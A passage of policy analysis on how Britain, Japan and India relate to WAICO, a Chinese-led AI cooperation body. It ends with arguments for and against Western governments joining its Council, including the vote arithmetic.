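Britain has shifted its focus from AI safety towards security and its alliance with Washington. It invited China to Bletchley in 2023, so it is not opposed in principle to discussing AI with Beijing. Since then it has declined to sign the Paris declaration and has signed the San Francisco Declaration. Its AI Security Institute still examines frontier models, including the Chinese model Kimi K3, and WAICO has nothing comparable to give British specialists a reason to join.

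Japan led the G7's Hiroshima process and belonged to Pax Silica from the beginning. There is clearer evidence of its commitment to Western institutions than of any disagreement with WAICO's aims. Japan did not mention human rights at the UN's Geneva dialogue, which suggests that shared political values only partly explain its position. Its security alliance with the United States probably matters more.

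### India between the groups

India's absence hurts WAICO more than any European country's. The organisation presents itself as a home for the Global South, and India has more people than all of WAICO's African signatories combined. Most of India's partners in BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation signed. India instead signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, four months after the WAICO ceremony.

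India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps as security threats after a deadly clash on the two countries' border in 2020. This suggests that it is unlikely to want its AI standards coordinated from Shanghai, though it may have joined Pax Silica more for chips and investment than because of WAICO.

India, too, wants to speak for developing countries. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. The hosts had changed the summit's name from "safety" in Britain to "action" in Paris and "impact" in India, as attention moved from the dangers of frontier models to the uses of AI. That brought the series closer to the concerns of WAICO's signatories. A developing country could discuss access to AI in New Delhi without joining a Chinese organisation, although a summit has no permanent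 staff to carry out its agreements.

India could still take part in the regional AI centres that Xi promised, so it has not cut itself off from Chinese projects. Unlike Brazil, India did not sign, but their positions are otherwise similar.

### Whether Western governments underrate WAICO

One reason to take WAICO more seriously is the demand for what it offers. Governments that made submissions to the UN dialogue gave top priority to help with building their own AI capacity, and the American and European alternatives offer poor countries relatively little such help. If WAICO's standards spread by default, as SESEC warned, they could become normal in dozens of countries without European engineers having helped write them.

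Western governments have also given up votes by not joining the Council. If the 27 EU states and the four other G7 members (Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States) joined the present 38 signatories, the Council would have 69 members. A proposal without consensus would then need 46 votes if everyone attended, so the present 38 would need the support of at least eight new members. Acting together, the Western members could block any decision, including one on standards.

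The argument against joining now is that WAICO has done nothing yet that would need blocking. Western governments would be lending their standing to a Chinese project and paying part of its costs before they knew what it would do. The Council might also reject them. European governments can still work with the same countries through the UN, where they are already members.

Waiting is reasonable on those grounds, so long as a government watches what WAICO does and can join or object later. Warning other countries away is harder to defend. If a health ministry turns down Chinese training on Washington's advice, it still has nobody to train its staff, and G7 and EU governments are free to offer that training themselves.
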